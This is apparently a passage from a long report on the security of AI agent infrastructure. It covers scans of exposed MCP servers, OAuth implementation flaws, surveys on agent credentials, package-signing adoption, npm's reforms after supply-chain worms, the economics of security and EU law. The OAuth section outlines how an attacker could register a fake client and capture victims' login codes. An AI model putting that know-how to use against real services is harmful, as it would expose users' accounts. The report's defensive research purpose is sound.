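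Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One exception let anyone who reached it query over 5,000 of a company's customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and had left out authentication by mistake. The study doesn't give the sample size, so readers can't use it to estimate how many of the other open servers expose something important.

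The percentages are also based on network addresses rather than separate services. When Zhou and colleagues later reviewed 1,118 of the OAuth servers by hand, they set aside 387 as redundant, for example because one operator ran several copies. The share of distinct services that are open could therefore be higher or lower than 40%, depending on how common copies are among the open servers compared with the others.

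Padilla, an independent researcher, ran four scans in July 2026 using eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories, FOFA and Shodan. The scans confirmed 640 servers, and Padilla actively tested 414 of them for weaknesses. The main finding was that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. This measures something different from the earlier study's result, which looks far better.

| Scan | Servers | Result | Main distortion |
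|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 40.55% needed no credential | Counts copies of one service separately |
| Padilla, third scan | 464 | 22.8% needed no credential to call a tool | Leaves out servers that demand a login at the first message |
| Padilla, tested servers | 414 | 91.8% had no OAuth | Tests only servers that admitted the scanner; counts those with API keys as lacking OAuth |

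Padilla's tests excluded any server that answered the scanner's first message by demanding a login, so it is unsurprising that few of the tested servers had OAuth. The paper also seems inconsistent, because it describes all testing as limited to servers with no authentication requirement, yet only 106 of 464 servers (22.8%) fitted that description in the third scan, the only one with a count. The 22.8% is therefore a better comparison with the earlier study's 40.55%, though the two scans found their servers in different ways.

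Padilla's more worrying finding is that 687 tools across the 640 servers appeared to run operating-system commands for callers without any credential. If the count is right, a stranger could take over some of these machines by using a tool as intended. Padilla identified the tools mainly from their names, descriptions and parameters, so some may be harmless or confined.

Neither study can provide a stable count of servers. Three days after Padilla's third scan, 193 of the 464 servers (41.6%) no longer responded. Many were probably experiments on hosting services that let a developer put a server online within minutes. A scan counts each of them the same as a server that thousands of people use every day.

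### Flaws in every OAuth server tested

OAuth is of little use if the server implements it badly. To test how well servers implement it, Zhou and colleagues needed ones where a new agent could register automatically, and 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised this. They removed 387 redundant servers, 32 that turned out to need no login, 573 they couldn't test and seven that skipped the user's approval, which left 119.

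All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and the researchers confirmed 325 in total. On 114 servers, an attacker could register a fake agent and choose the address where login codes were sent. The attacker would then send a victim a link to the real login page. If the victim logged in and approved the request, the attacker would receive the code and could exchange it for an access token to the victim's account.

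This attack needs the victim's cooperation, and the researchers did not take over real accounts. But the login page is genuine, and on 72 of the 119 servers the approval page didn't show where the code would go, so even a careful user might not have noticed anything wrong.

The protocol made this flaw easy to introduce. The March 2025 revision recommended automatic registration because agents can't know every server in advance. It allowed codes to be sent to any encrypted web address and left further restrictions to each server's operator. A developer could have followed those instructions and still built a login that attackers could abuse this way.

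PKCE was often weak too. On 81 servers, the authorisation server accepted logins without PKCE's random secret or with a form of it that offers no protection, so a stolen code could be enough by itself to gain access.

The 119 servers don't represent all MCP servers with OAuth. They make up about 5% of the OAuth servers found, and all of them had automatic registration, the feature behind the most common flaw. More than half of the OAuth servers found didn't advertise this feature. The researchers also excluded 316 servers because of strict company access controls, and these servers were probably better protected than average.

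Flawed OAuth is also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts and colleagues in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Among the providers that supported PKCE, 43% let an attacker bypass it. The MCP servers' rate was higher, at 68%, but the two studies chose their samples differently.

Of the 119 MCP servers, 81 logged in to another service on the user's behalf, which created further problems. On 12 servers, PKCE protected the agent's login but not this second one. On seven, an attacker could alter the return address carried inside the second login. One of these seven managed database projects for its users. An attacker who changed the return address in a link and persuaded a user to click it could have received that user's login code and taken over the account.

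### What companies report about their agents

In one of several surveys on how companies' agents log in, 44% of 285 IT and security professionals said they "use or plan to use" static API keys for agents, and 43% said the same of usernames and passwords (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, ran the survey in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for it and helped write the questions.

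Strata's summary omits the words "plan to" and presents both figures as current use. This matters because Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 40% of the organisations had agents in production, so many of the others must have been describing a pilot or an intention. Help Net Security's *AI agents behave like users, but don’t follow the same rules* adds that fewer respondents had adopted OAuth with PKCE or SPIFFE than keys and passwords.

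A second survey by the same group, in January 2026, appears more encouraging. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, funded it and helped write the questionnaire. In the survey, 228 professionals described how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts (Baron, 2026). The most common answer was an application or workload identity (52%), followed by a shared service account (43%), a dedicated identity for the agent (36%) and a human user's identity (31%). These add up to well over 100%, so many respondents must have given more than one answer.

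Some of the 52% may still use static keys, because a program can have its own named identity and still prove it with a password that never changes. A separate question about how often companies replace agents' credentials is a better measure of the switch away from static keys. Only 20% reported replacing credentials continuously or at every use, as happens with short-lived tokens. Another 17% replaced them daily or weekly, 21% monthly or less often, and 9% rarely or never. The largest group, 33%, didn't know.

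Baron also found that 68% of organisations could not very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, as one would expect if agents borrow their users' accounts. After a theft, such an organisation would have trouble telling whether the employee, the agent or the thief took a given action.

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed more than 500 security professionals and reports that the survey's sponsors had no role in its design or analysis. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* gives the most quoted result, that 92% of organisations fail to replace machine credentials every 90 days. According to *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026), the other 8% replace more than three-quarters of their credentials on that schedule, so a company that replaced 70% would be among the 92%.

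In the survey, 59% of organisations replace fewer than half of their service accounts, API keys and similar credentials each quarter. Most of these credentials existed before agents did. Since 73% of the organisations use agents or other automation that needs credentials, some agents probably depend on these old ones, but the survey doesn't show how many.

### Why surveys and scans disagree

The scans found static credentials on 29% of public MCP servers, while 44% of companies in the Strata survey used or planned to use static API keys. These figures are compatible because a company can report using API keys even if only one of its agents does, while the scans count individual servers that are reachable from the public internet.

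Scans and surveys also cover different connections. A scan can show what an MCP server requires from an agent, but generally not how the user controls the agent or which key the server uses for the database behind it. The surveys cover agents' access to all kinds of systems, many of which don't use MCP, and Baron notes that the Aembit survey didn't measure the adoption of any particular protocol. Respondents may also be wrong about their own systems. Before the researchers' report, the company with the exposed customer records would presumably have described that server as internal, and a survey couldn't have revealed the mistake.

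## Do incidents, mandates or defaults get controls adopted?

The Model Context Protocol leaves login optional, and many of the controls that protect packages are optional too. People might adopt these controls because an attack alarmed them, because a registry required it, or because the controls were on by default. The best evidence on which of these works comes from package signing between 2015 and 2023.

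### Signing on four registries

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared registries that treated signing differently. They could not assign publishers to registries at random, so they ran a quasi-experiment, which uses existing differences. In packages with at least five versions, they checked nearly 30 million files, container images and saved changes to AI models for signatures.

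| Registry | Approach to signing | Signed in 2023 | Signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Discouraged from 2018, removed in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | No stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central and PyPI both used PGP, which requires each publisher to look after a long-lived key. Nearly all publishers signed on Maven Central, where signing was mandatory, but hardly any did on PyPI, where it was optional. Few publishers signed on Docker Hub, but every signature there was valid because its built-in tool, Docker Content Trust, blocks uploads of bad signatures.

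Schorlemmer and colleagues counted a signature as a failure if its key had expired by the time they looked, even if the key was valid when the publisher signed. Expired keys account for 15 of the 27 percentage points of failure on Maven Central. But among the Maven files whose keys had expired, publishers had signed 16.8% after the expiry date, which suggests that hardly anybody was checking.

To find out what changes publishers' behaviour, the researchers listed registry policy changes, attacks, government guidance and industry standards from those years. They formally tested four of these events by comparing the daily share of signed releases before and after each one, assuming that any effect would appear within six months.

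Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that registry policy affects signing more than public knowledge of attacks does. Signing on PyPI fell after March 2018, when the registry removed features that had encouraged it. Signing on Docker Hub rose after September 2019, when the registry began to show more information about each image. The study also examined two attacks, the April 2019 break-in at Docker Hub and the compromise of SolarWinds, and found no change in signing after either that met its 1% threshold for significance.

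Only 2.5% of the Docker Hub images in the study were signed, but once a publisher had signed one image in a package, the chance that a later one was signed rose to 88%. The researchers concluded that getting started is the hard part because learning to sign takes effort. The figures could equally mean that a few careful publishers sign everything and the rest never start.

### How firm is the result?

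Three of the tests on attacks came close to the threshold. Signing changed on Docker Hub after the break-in, and on both Docker Hub and Maven Central after SolarWinds, each time with a p-value of 0.021. All three results would have been statistically significant at the more common 5% threshold. The effects were small, at 0.12 to 0.14 on the study's scale, compared with 0.23 and 0.39 for the two policy changes. Signing on Docker Hub also shifted by 0.15 after PyPI's 2018 change, which is very unlikely to have affected people who publish container images, so shifts of this size probably have many causes.

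The Docker Hub evidence is weaker than it looks. Signing there rose sharply at the start of 2020, about four months after the website change and nine months after the break-in. The test only counted events within six months of a rise, so it could link this one to the website change but not to the break-in. If publishers had taken most of a year to react to the break-in, the data would look the same. The website change also didn't require publishers to sign, and it is not obvious why showing more details about images would have led people to sign them.

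Maven Central's requirement is older than the data, so nobody could compare signing before and after it. The comparison with other registries assumes that their publishers are otherwise alike, but differences between publishers would not easily explain a gap between 97% and 1%. The evidence that mandates increase adoption is much stronger than the evidence that incidents don't.

The SolarWinds attack was also an odd test of whether attacks encourage signing. SolarWinds had signed the backdoored update with its real certificate, so a maintainer who understood the attack had no particular reason to start signing.

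Above all, the data end in 2023, before the xz backdoor and before worms began spreading through npm. Those attacks repeatedly hit ordinary maintainers. Such attacks may influence whether individual projects adopt controls. Tanaka and colleagues counted popular repositories that had added a cooldown to Dependabot and found the largest monthly increases in March and April 2026, around the time of the axios attack. They could not separate the attack's effect from the ordinary spread of a new feature, and most of the repositories still had no cooldown at the end of April.

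### Did the worms move npm instead?

An attack that has little direct effect on maintainers could still change what they do if the registry responds by changing its rules. A study that treats attacks and registry policy as separate causes would miss this connection.

GitHub says an incident sped up its own decisions about npm. In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, published in September 2025 after the first wave of the Shai-Hulud worm, GitHub said it had meant to let the use of trusted publishing grow "organically", but that "attackers have shown us that they are not waiting". In a later post, it said the worm had led to a new security plan for npm and a faster roll-out of trusted publishing. GitHub has reasons to present itself as responsive, but in these posts it also in effect admits that its earlier approach was too slow.

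The changes that followed vary a good deal in how much they ask of maintainers.

| Date | Change | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | New tokens that can publish expire after 7 days by default and 90 at most | Everyone who creates a token |
| May 2026 | Staged publishing | Projects that opt in |
| June 2026 | An important account that changes its email address or uses a recovery code can't publish for 72 hours | Automatic |
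| June 2026 | Workflows that strangers can trigger may read the shared cache but not change it | Automatic |
| July 2026 | npm 12 blocks dependencies' install scripts | Everyone who upgrades |
| July 2026 | Dependabot waits three days before proposing a routine update | Automatic, with an opt-out |
| September 2026 | Tokens that can stage a release but not publish it | Projects that opt in |
| January 2027 (planned) | Tokens that bypass two-factor authentication can't publish directly | Automatic |

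Several of these closely match particular attacks. The TanStack attacker poisoned a shared cache on 11 May 2026, and in June GitHub stopped untrusted workflows from changing the cache. The axios attacker changed the email address on the maintainer's account. Under the June rule, that change would have frozen the account for three days if npm counted it as important, but an attacker who knows the rule can avoid the freeze by not changing the address.

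The dates don't prove that the attacks caused the reforms, and some of the work began earlier. PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025, two months before Shai-Hulud. After researchers reported the SlugFest flaw, which no known attack has used, npm set a 48-hour limit on unused trusted publishers. *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* (Smith, 2026) calls this a small change. The worms most likely affected how fast npm moved and how much disruption it would accept.

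A single attack did not get npm to change its default. The eslint-scope attack of July 2018 used an install script, but npm kept running such scripts by default for another eight years, until version 12 came out on 8 July 2026. pnpm had blocked them eighteen months earlier, so a working example existed before the worm appeared.

npm had a reason to hesitate, because some packages need these scripts. According to GitHub, npm 12 also blocks packages that compile part of themselves during installation, unless the project has approved them. To soften the change, GitHub first released a version that only showed warnings. Other reforms were harder on maintainers. Gooding (2026), in *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens*, reports that the withdrawal of npm's oldest kind of token disrupted their work. GitHub's plan had also promised that tokens would last seven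 days, but GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced seven days as the default and 90 as the limit.

Cooldowns then spread to tools that the worms had not used. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, found that more tools added cooldowns than any other feature between May and early September 2026. These tools include Bundler, which installs Ruby packages, and an experimental version of Cargo, which does the same for Rust. If attacks on npm prompted these changes, a study of responses on npm alone would have missed them.

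### How far opt-in controls and new defaults reach

Staged publishing, in which a maintainer has to approve each release, is the strongest of npm's reforms, but maintainers have to opt in. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* recommends letting the publishing workflow only stage releases, so that npm rejects its attempts to publish directly. An attacker who took over the workflow, as in the TanStack attack, would also have to deceive or compromise a maintainer. Since September 2026, maintainers can approve a release only after npm has scanned it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

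There seems to be no public count of the projects that use it. Commit, a company that scores packages, first detected packages using it on 19 June 2026, about a month after the launch. They were nanoid, nanospy and preact. nanoid has 208 million downloads a week, so even one adopter can matter a great deal, but three packages don't show how common adoption is across the rest of npm. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) claims that trusted publishing covers a "large majority" of npm publishers, but that counts publishers whose build service supports the feature, whether or not they use it.

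InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* points out that the changes people receive automatically are the moderate ones. This is probably because a three-day delay on routine updates has little effect on most projects, while staging requires a person to act on every release. GitHub has gone partway toward making staging automatic by making it the default for new trusted publishers.

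Dependabot's cooldown offers the clearest comparison between an option and a default, because it has been both. Tanaka and colleagues studied ten months when it was still optional. The repositories that chose it had a median of 360 contributors, compared with 179 for the others, and 55% of them published a security policy, compared with 34%. The projects that turned it on were mostly ones that were already well staffed and careful. Now that the cooldown is the default, it also applies to other projects unless they switch it off, and nobody has yet published figures on how many do.

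An installer's defaults protect only people who run a recent version. pnpm has had a one-day cooldown by default since version 11. In late September 2026, Santos-Grueiro looked at projects that had turned on pnpm's optional evidence rule. Their developers presumably care about security more than most, but of the 3,441 project files that named an exact version of pnpm, 34% named version 10 or earlier. An old version can also ignore a setting it doesn't recognise. Nesbitt mentions a case in which an old pnpm skipped a cooldown the user had configured. npm 12 and pnpm 12 stop with an error when they find an unknown setting.

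Rules enforced on a registry's own servers take effect without anyone upgrading. Examples include npm's token limits and account holds for publishers, and PyPI's freeze on older releases, which Trent (2026) describes in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*.

### A requirement and a repeat victim on PyPI

PyPI has required two-factor authentication for publishing since the start of 2024, after phasing the rule in, starting with new accounts and its test site. Stronger second factors, such as hardware keys, resist fake login pages but remain optional. By the end of 2025, PyPI reported that more than 52% of active users had one. That is far more than the share of publishers who ever signed anything voluntarily, perhaps because people who must set up a second factor anyway need little extra effort to choose a stronger one.

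The requirement did not protect LiteLLM in March 2026, because the attackers had a publishing token and did not need to log in. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions before PyPI blocked them. PyPI staff then worked with LiteLLM and telnyx, a second victim of the same campaign, and both projects adopted trusted publishing. LiteLLM also rebuilt its release system and began publishing attestations, though not consistently.

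Both projects improved their security within weeks, so an attack can clearly prompt its victims to act. They are poor evidence of how other projects would behave, because both had just been attacked and had PyPI's security staff advising them.

The new controls also failed to prevent a second compromise. According to LiteLLM, the project's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0 on 21 October 2026. In November the project replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing. This leaves no stored key to steal, but a compromised pipeline can still produce a valid signature. A project that has just lost a token has good reason to stop using tokens, but doing so may not prevent the next attack.

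### Signing schemes that people abandoned

PGP failed on PyPI partly because signatures were hard to check. A user had to find the publisher's public key, usually on a key server run by a third party. Schorlemmer and colleagues tried eight such servers, and only four responded reliably. For signatures from 2023, the key was missing in 23% of cases and revoked in another 19%. PyPI (2024) concluded from its own review that neither it nor its users could verify many of the old signatures. Because so few signatures were usable, installers had little reason to check them and publishers had little reason to make more.

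Docker Content Trust solved most of the problems publishers had with signing images. It came with Docker's own software, managed the cryptographic material and produced no invalid signatures. Signing still peaked at a few percent of images and had dropped to 1% by 2023, and Docker has since begun to retire the system. Good tools help publishers who have already decided to sign, but Docker's client accepted unsigned images by default, so publishers lost nothing by not signing.

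Public-key pinning on the web had the opposite problem, because browsers enforced it strictly. A website could tell visitors' browsers to accept only certain keys for the next few weeks or months, which would expose an attacker with a false certificate. But if the site's owner lost the keys, every returning visitor's browser would refuse to connect until the period ran out, and the owner had no way to fix this. Few sites took the risk, and the main browsers dropped the feature.

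The people who designed PyPI's attestations had studied some of these failures. Trail of Bits says a key design constraint was that attestations be on by default, and it chose keyless signing to avoid key management. According to Sigstore, a project that uses trusted publishing and the standard GitHub workflow produces attestations automatically. PyPI also rejects attestations it can't verify, so useless ones can't pile up as PGP signatures did.

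In 2025, the first full year of attestations, 17% of uploads to PyPI had one. PGP signatures had covered 1.2% of the files that Schorlemmer and colleagues examined from 2015 to 2023. The samples differ, but hardly enough to explain a fourteenfold gap. The other 83% of uploads show the limit of this kind of default, which takes effect only after a maintainer chooses to set up trusted publishing.

Web encryption was adopted much more widely. In late 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically, which let hosting companies encrypt their customers' sites without involving the customers. Over roughly the next four years, encrypted pages grew from a minority of the pages people visited to a large majority. Browsers also contributed by starting to label unencrypted sites as not secure, which gave site owners an incentive that publishers on PyPI and Docker Hub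 never had.

### Which conditions do agent registries meet?

Publishers adopted the controls that spread without making a separate decision, because either a registry required the controls or a tool applied them. Attestations and web certificates also freed publishers from managing keys by hand. Maven Central's signature requirement succeeded without this convenience, but many of the signatures were invalid.

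A widely used control still protects nobody unless a program checks the result and acts on it. Browsers do this for web certificates, but most package installers ignore attestations. The fate of pinning also shows that strict enforcement is tolerable only if honest mistakes are easy to correct.

Agent registries meet these conditions for some controls and hardly at all for signing.

| Control | Applies to every publisher | No long-lived signing key to manage | A failure blocks the software | Effect of blocking on honest publishers |
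|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership check in the official MCP Registry | Yes | Yes, with a GitHub login | Yes | Small, since they can correct the name and try again |
| ClawHub's scanning of skills | Yes | Yes | Only for the 0.3% labelled malicious | Large, if ClawHub also blocked the third labelled suspicious |
| Attestations on MCP packages from npm or PyPI | Only with trusted publishing | Yes | No | Large at present, since most packages probably have none |
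| Signatures on skills | No | Depends on the method | No | Large, since few publishers sign |

ClawHub added most of its scanning after the ClawHavoc campaign, which fits the idea that attacks lead to adoption by prompting registries to act. Like npm's account holds, scanning requires nothing of publishers. As of May 2026, ClawHub also planned to add a signing step, which would meet the first two conditions if ClawHub signed each skill itself. Such a signature would show that nobody had altered the skill after ClawHub released it, but not who wrote it.

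MCP servers on npm already benefit from npm's reforms. The new block on install scripts has a separate setting for programs launched through npx, which is how people run many local servers. The official MCP Registry already looks up each npm package to check the server's name, and it could record in the same step whether the package has an attestation. Requiring attestations would exclude most publishers today, but the Registry could begin with new servers, much as npm did with staging.

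Requiring controls may be easier early in a registry's life. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, so publishers who joined later have always had to sign, whereas npm now has to change the habits of people who have published the same way for years. The official Registry is still in preview, so publishers have reason to expect changes. However, a strict registry can lose publishers to an easier alternative. Anyone who dislikes ClawHub's rules can put a skill on GitHub instead, and an agent will still load it.

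## Who pays for these controls, and who bears the loss without them?

A publisher who moves a skill from a strict registry to GitHub saves the effort of following the registry's rules. If an attacker later takes over the skill, the people who installed it bear most of the damage. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because the people who bear it had no say in the publisher's decision.

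Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued in a 2006 *Science* review of the economics of information security that systems are prone to fail when the people who guard them don't suffer from the failure. One of their examples was card fraud. American banks had to refund a disputed transaction or show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could reject complaints much more easily. British banks nonetheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew they could dismiss complaints and grew careless.

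The people who do the security work and the people who bear the loss are even more separate in open-source software. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) cites an estimate that open-source components make up about 80% of the code in a typical codebase. Companies earn money from products that contain this code, while the maintainers who would have to secure it may earn nothing.

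### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a volunteer maintains an MCP server with 2,000 users. Approving every release with a second factor takes the maintainer 20 hours a year, or $1,000 at $50 an hour, and cuts the yearly chance of a compromise from 2% to 0.5%. A compromise would cost each user $200, mostly in time spent replacing credentials, and would cost the maintainer $10,000 in cleanup and lost reputation.

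The users' total loss in a compromise would be 2,000 × $200, or $400,000. Reducing the risk by 1.5 percentage points therefore saves them an expected $6,000 a year and saves the maintainer $150. The maintainer spends $1,000 to achieve this, so society gains $5,150 overall, but the maintainer ends up $850 worse off.

A control is worth its cost to society when r × (N × L + M) is greater than C, where r is the reduction in the yearly chance of a compromise, N is the number of users, L is the loss per user, M is the maintainer's own loss and C is the yearly cost of the control. It is worth the cost to the maintainer only when r × M is greater than C, regardless of the number of users.

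The users could in principle pay for the control themselves, since each saves $3 a year and 50 cents from each would cover the cost. But each user does better if the others pay, and collecting 2,000 payments of 50 cents would probably cost more than it raised.

Outside pressure can change the maintainer's sum in several ways:

| Change | Effect on the sum | Maintainer's yearly gain from adopting |
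|---|---|---|
| None | Costs $1,000, saves $150 | −$850 |
| The registry builds the control in, leaving two hours of work | Cost falls to $100 | +$50 |
| The maintainer becomes liable for 20% of users' losses | Own loss in a compromise rises to $90,000 | +$350 |
| A customer worth $2,000 a year in profit insists on the control | Adopting keeps the contract | +$1,150 |

The registry must pay to build the default, but it can spread that cost over thousands of packages. Liability would change the maintainer's decision once it covered about a seventh of the users' losses. But under full liability, the maintainer would still owe an expected $2,000 a year in compensation for the remaining 0.5% risk, and a volunteer who earns nothing from the server would be wise to stop publishing it.

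The 2% risk is probably far too high for an ordinary package. Santos-Grueiro counted 1,654 established npm packages that attackers compromised in about three and a half years. Even if npm had only one million packages, about 0.05% of them would be compromised each year. If the control again removed three-quarters of the risk, its benefit to society would exceed its cost only on servers with more than about 13,000 users. Cutting the cost to $100 would lower that threshold to about 1,300. The real risk varies a great deal because attackers prefer popular packages, but the calculation supports strict rules for popular packages and cheap defaults for the rest.

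The example also leaves out worms, which cause financial losses for people who never installed the original server. Those losses give the server's maintainer no extra reason to prevent worms.

### Buyers who can't see what they are getting

Users might still reward careful publishers if they could recognise them. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to show that sellers of good products can be driven out when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose a carefully built server costs $80 to make and is worth $100 to a buyer, while a carelessly built one costs $40 and is worth $50. If half the servers on sale are carefully built and buyers can't tell which, they will offer at most $75. Careful sellers would lose $5 on each sale, so they leave the market. Buyers then expect only carelessly built servers and offer $50.

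Anderson and Moore applied this argument to software security. Many MCP servers and skills are free, so their developers compete for users on features and release speed rather than price, but security work that users can't see goes unrewarded in much the same way. There is almost no link between an MCP server's GitHub stars and its weaknesses, which fits this account.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of hardware and software products, similarly attributes poor security, in its opening paragraph, partly to users' lack of information, which prevents them from choosing secure products. As part of the remedy, products that meet the law's requirements will carry the CE mark, a label already used on toys and electronics. Organisations that support free software without selling it are not allowed to put the mark on that software, so the free components inside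 many agents will remain hard for buyers to judge.

Signatures only partly solve the problem, because they identify the publisher without showing how careful the publisher was. Kalu and Davis also note that publishers have to create signatures and users or intermediaries have to verify them, and that both groups have limited incentives to do so.

Many companies fetch packages through internal copies of a registry, or carry them on storage devices into networks with no internet connection. Kalu and Davis argue that a signature stays with a package on these routes, while the registry's own protections don't. These companies would therefore benefit most from signatures, but the publishers have to do the signing.

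### Should a young registry wait?

A new registry needs publishers to attract users and users to attract publishers, so each obstacle its operator adds to publishing may help a competitor. Anderson observed that owners of earlier software platforms attracted outside developers with easy access and added security after they had won the market. ClawHub at first let anyone with a week-old GitHub account publish a skill, which fits this pattern, though inexperience could explain it equally well.

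Waiting can also be reasonable. Standards for agents are still changing. The Model Context Protocol recommended automatic registration of agents in March 2025 and deprecated it in July 2026, so developers who adopted it promptly now have to replace it. Strict rules break legitimate installs, and people who have to override a rule every week may switch it off. Registry operators who know little about how attackers will behave may choose the wrong control.

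The last argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because attackers have since repeatedly used fake prerequisites, stolen publishing tokens and delayed malicious updates against agent software, and the controls against these methods are well known.

Delay also makes a change more expensive, because more publishers have to adapt to it. If each existing publisher needs two hours at $50 an hour, the change costs $100,000 for a registry with 1,000 publishers and $5 million for one with 50,000. Other people will also have built tools that rely on the old behaviour, a problem npm faced when it finally blocked install scripts by default.

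Whether to adopt a control early or wait probably depends on how hard it is to undo. A cooldown is a setting that somebody can change back in a minute, so an early mistake does little harm. A signature format for skills would commit every publisher and agent maker, which is a good reason to let competing proposals mature. In the meantime, a registry can record from its first day who uploaded each version and from which repository. That requires no common standard, and nobody can reliably reconstruct that information years later.

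### What practitioners say stops them

The ten practitioners at the industry summit that Rahman and colleagues organised in September 2025 described burdens that rarely appear in a budget. They received more alerts about vulnerable dependencies than they could handle, and their scanners often gave conflicting results. Automated updates broke builds, and developers had to step in. In most of their organisations, developers chose components themselves, and the security team became involved only after a tool flagged a problem.

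Many participants didn't know how to interpret the levels of SLSA, a framework for grading how well an organisation protects its builds, or how to apply them to their own systems. Those who wanted to verify provenance had to process large volumes of records, replace signing keys regularly, and check software across several systems, sometimes long after its release. Keyless signing removes only the work of managing keys.

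Participants said that developers adopt security practices when these fit into their existing work, and that orders from management don't last without developers' support. Executives were more willing to invest after an exercise in which staff attacked the company's own systems. In the worked example's terms, such an exercise corrects an underestimate of the risk without changing the risk itself.

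Several summit participants wanted a large platform such as Google or GitHub to publish vetted sets of open-source libraries, so that small teams wouldn't each have to examine the same packages. Like a registry default, this would let work done once serve many users. But the summit is weak evidence, because all ten participants worked for organisations active in software security, which leaves out the unpaid maintainers whose burden matters most in the example. It also took place before most of the known attacks on agent software.

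### Which outside incentives apply now?

Laws, customers and insurers can all make the party that could act bear more of the loss. In early December 2026 their reach was as follows:

| Incentive | Present state | Whom it binds | What it touches | Does it cover agent software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Companies that sell or otherwise monetise software in the EU | Incident reports, updates, vulnerability handling | Installed agents and tools, but few purely remote servers |
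| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 8 December 2026, once national law is in place | Manufacturers, including companies that build in others' components | Compensation for some kinds of harm | Yes, including cloud software, except non-commercial open source |
| US federal software attestation | Government-wide requirement ended in January 2026 | Suppliers to agencies that still ask for it | Secure development practices | Only when such an agency buys it |
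| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Research and public consultation | Nobody | Agent security and identity | Yes, it is the subject |
| Buyers' contract terms | Differ by buyer | Suppliers that sign the contract | Whatever the buyer specifies | If the contract says so |
| Cyber insurance | Differs by policy | Policyholders | Whatever the insurer asks about | Depends on the policy |

### The EU's reporting duties

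Manufacturers must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents through an online platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the time limits for successive stages of a report as 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026), the duty also covers products that the manufacturer released years ago or no longer supports, but manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems. Fines for manufacturers can reach €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, according to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*.

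Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers a piece of agent software depends on where the software runs and who makes money from it. The European Commission published non-binding guidance on these questions in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises its main points. Software that users install is covered if the maker supplies it commercially. Software that runs only on the maker's computers usually isn't, unless an installed product from the same maker needs it to work.

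On this reading, the law covers Claude Code, which Anthropic supplies as part of its business. It probably doesn't cover Sentry's remote MCP server, although a separate EU law on network security applies to larger cloud companies. An individual who gives away a PDF skill has no duties. A skill that contains only text may not count as software, whoever publishes it.

Free software can still be commercial under the act, for example if its maker uses it to sell another service or demands personal data for unrelated purposes. A donation link alone doesn't make a project commercial. Microsoft gives away agent-framework, so its duty to report the November 2026 hijacking would depend on whether it monetises the package in a way that counts as commercial.

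Organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use have lighter duties as "open-source software stewards". According to the European Commission, stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report incidents, but they cannot be fined. They do not yet have to submit reports through ENISA's platform.

The act leaves registries largely unaffected. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal rules, state that merely hosting software in a package manager or open repository does not put it on the market. npm, PyPI and ClawHub therefore do not have manufacturers' duties for the packages they host, even though registry policy has done more than anything else to spread signing. The law instead requires companies that build free components into their products to exercise due diligence on those components.

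That due diligence may do little against hijacked packages. The recitals suggest four possible checks: looking for a CE mark, reviewing the component's update history, searching vulnerability databases and running extra security tests. None of these involves checking a signature or provenance. On 31 March 2026, a company could have confirmed that axios was updated regularly and had no relevant entry in a vulnerability database, but still installed the trojan in the first hour.

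The act moves some of the cost away from volunteers. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a free component must tell the maintainer, fix the flaw in its own product and, where applicable, share the fix. The Commission may also set up voluntary security reviews of open-source software, and manufacturers, users or governments could pay for them. Companies that benefit from a component could then share the cost of checking it, which the 2,000 users in the example could not easily do otherwise.

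### Liability for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they were not careless. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. People generally can't sue a company under a directive until national law includes it.

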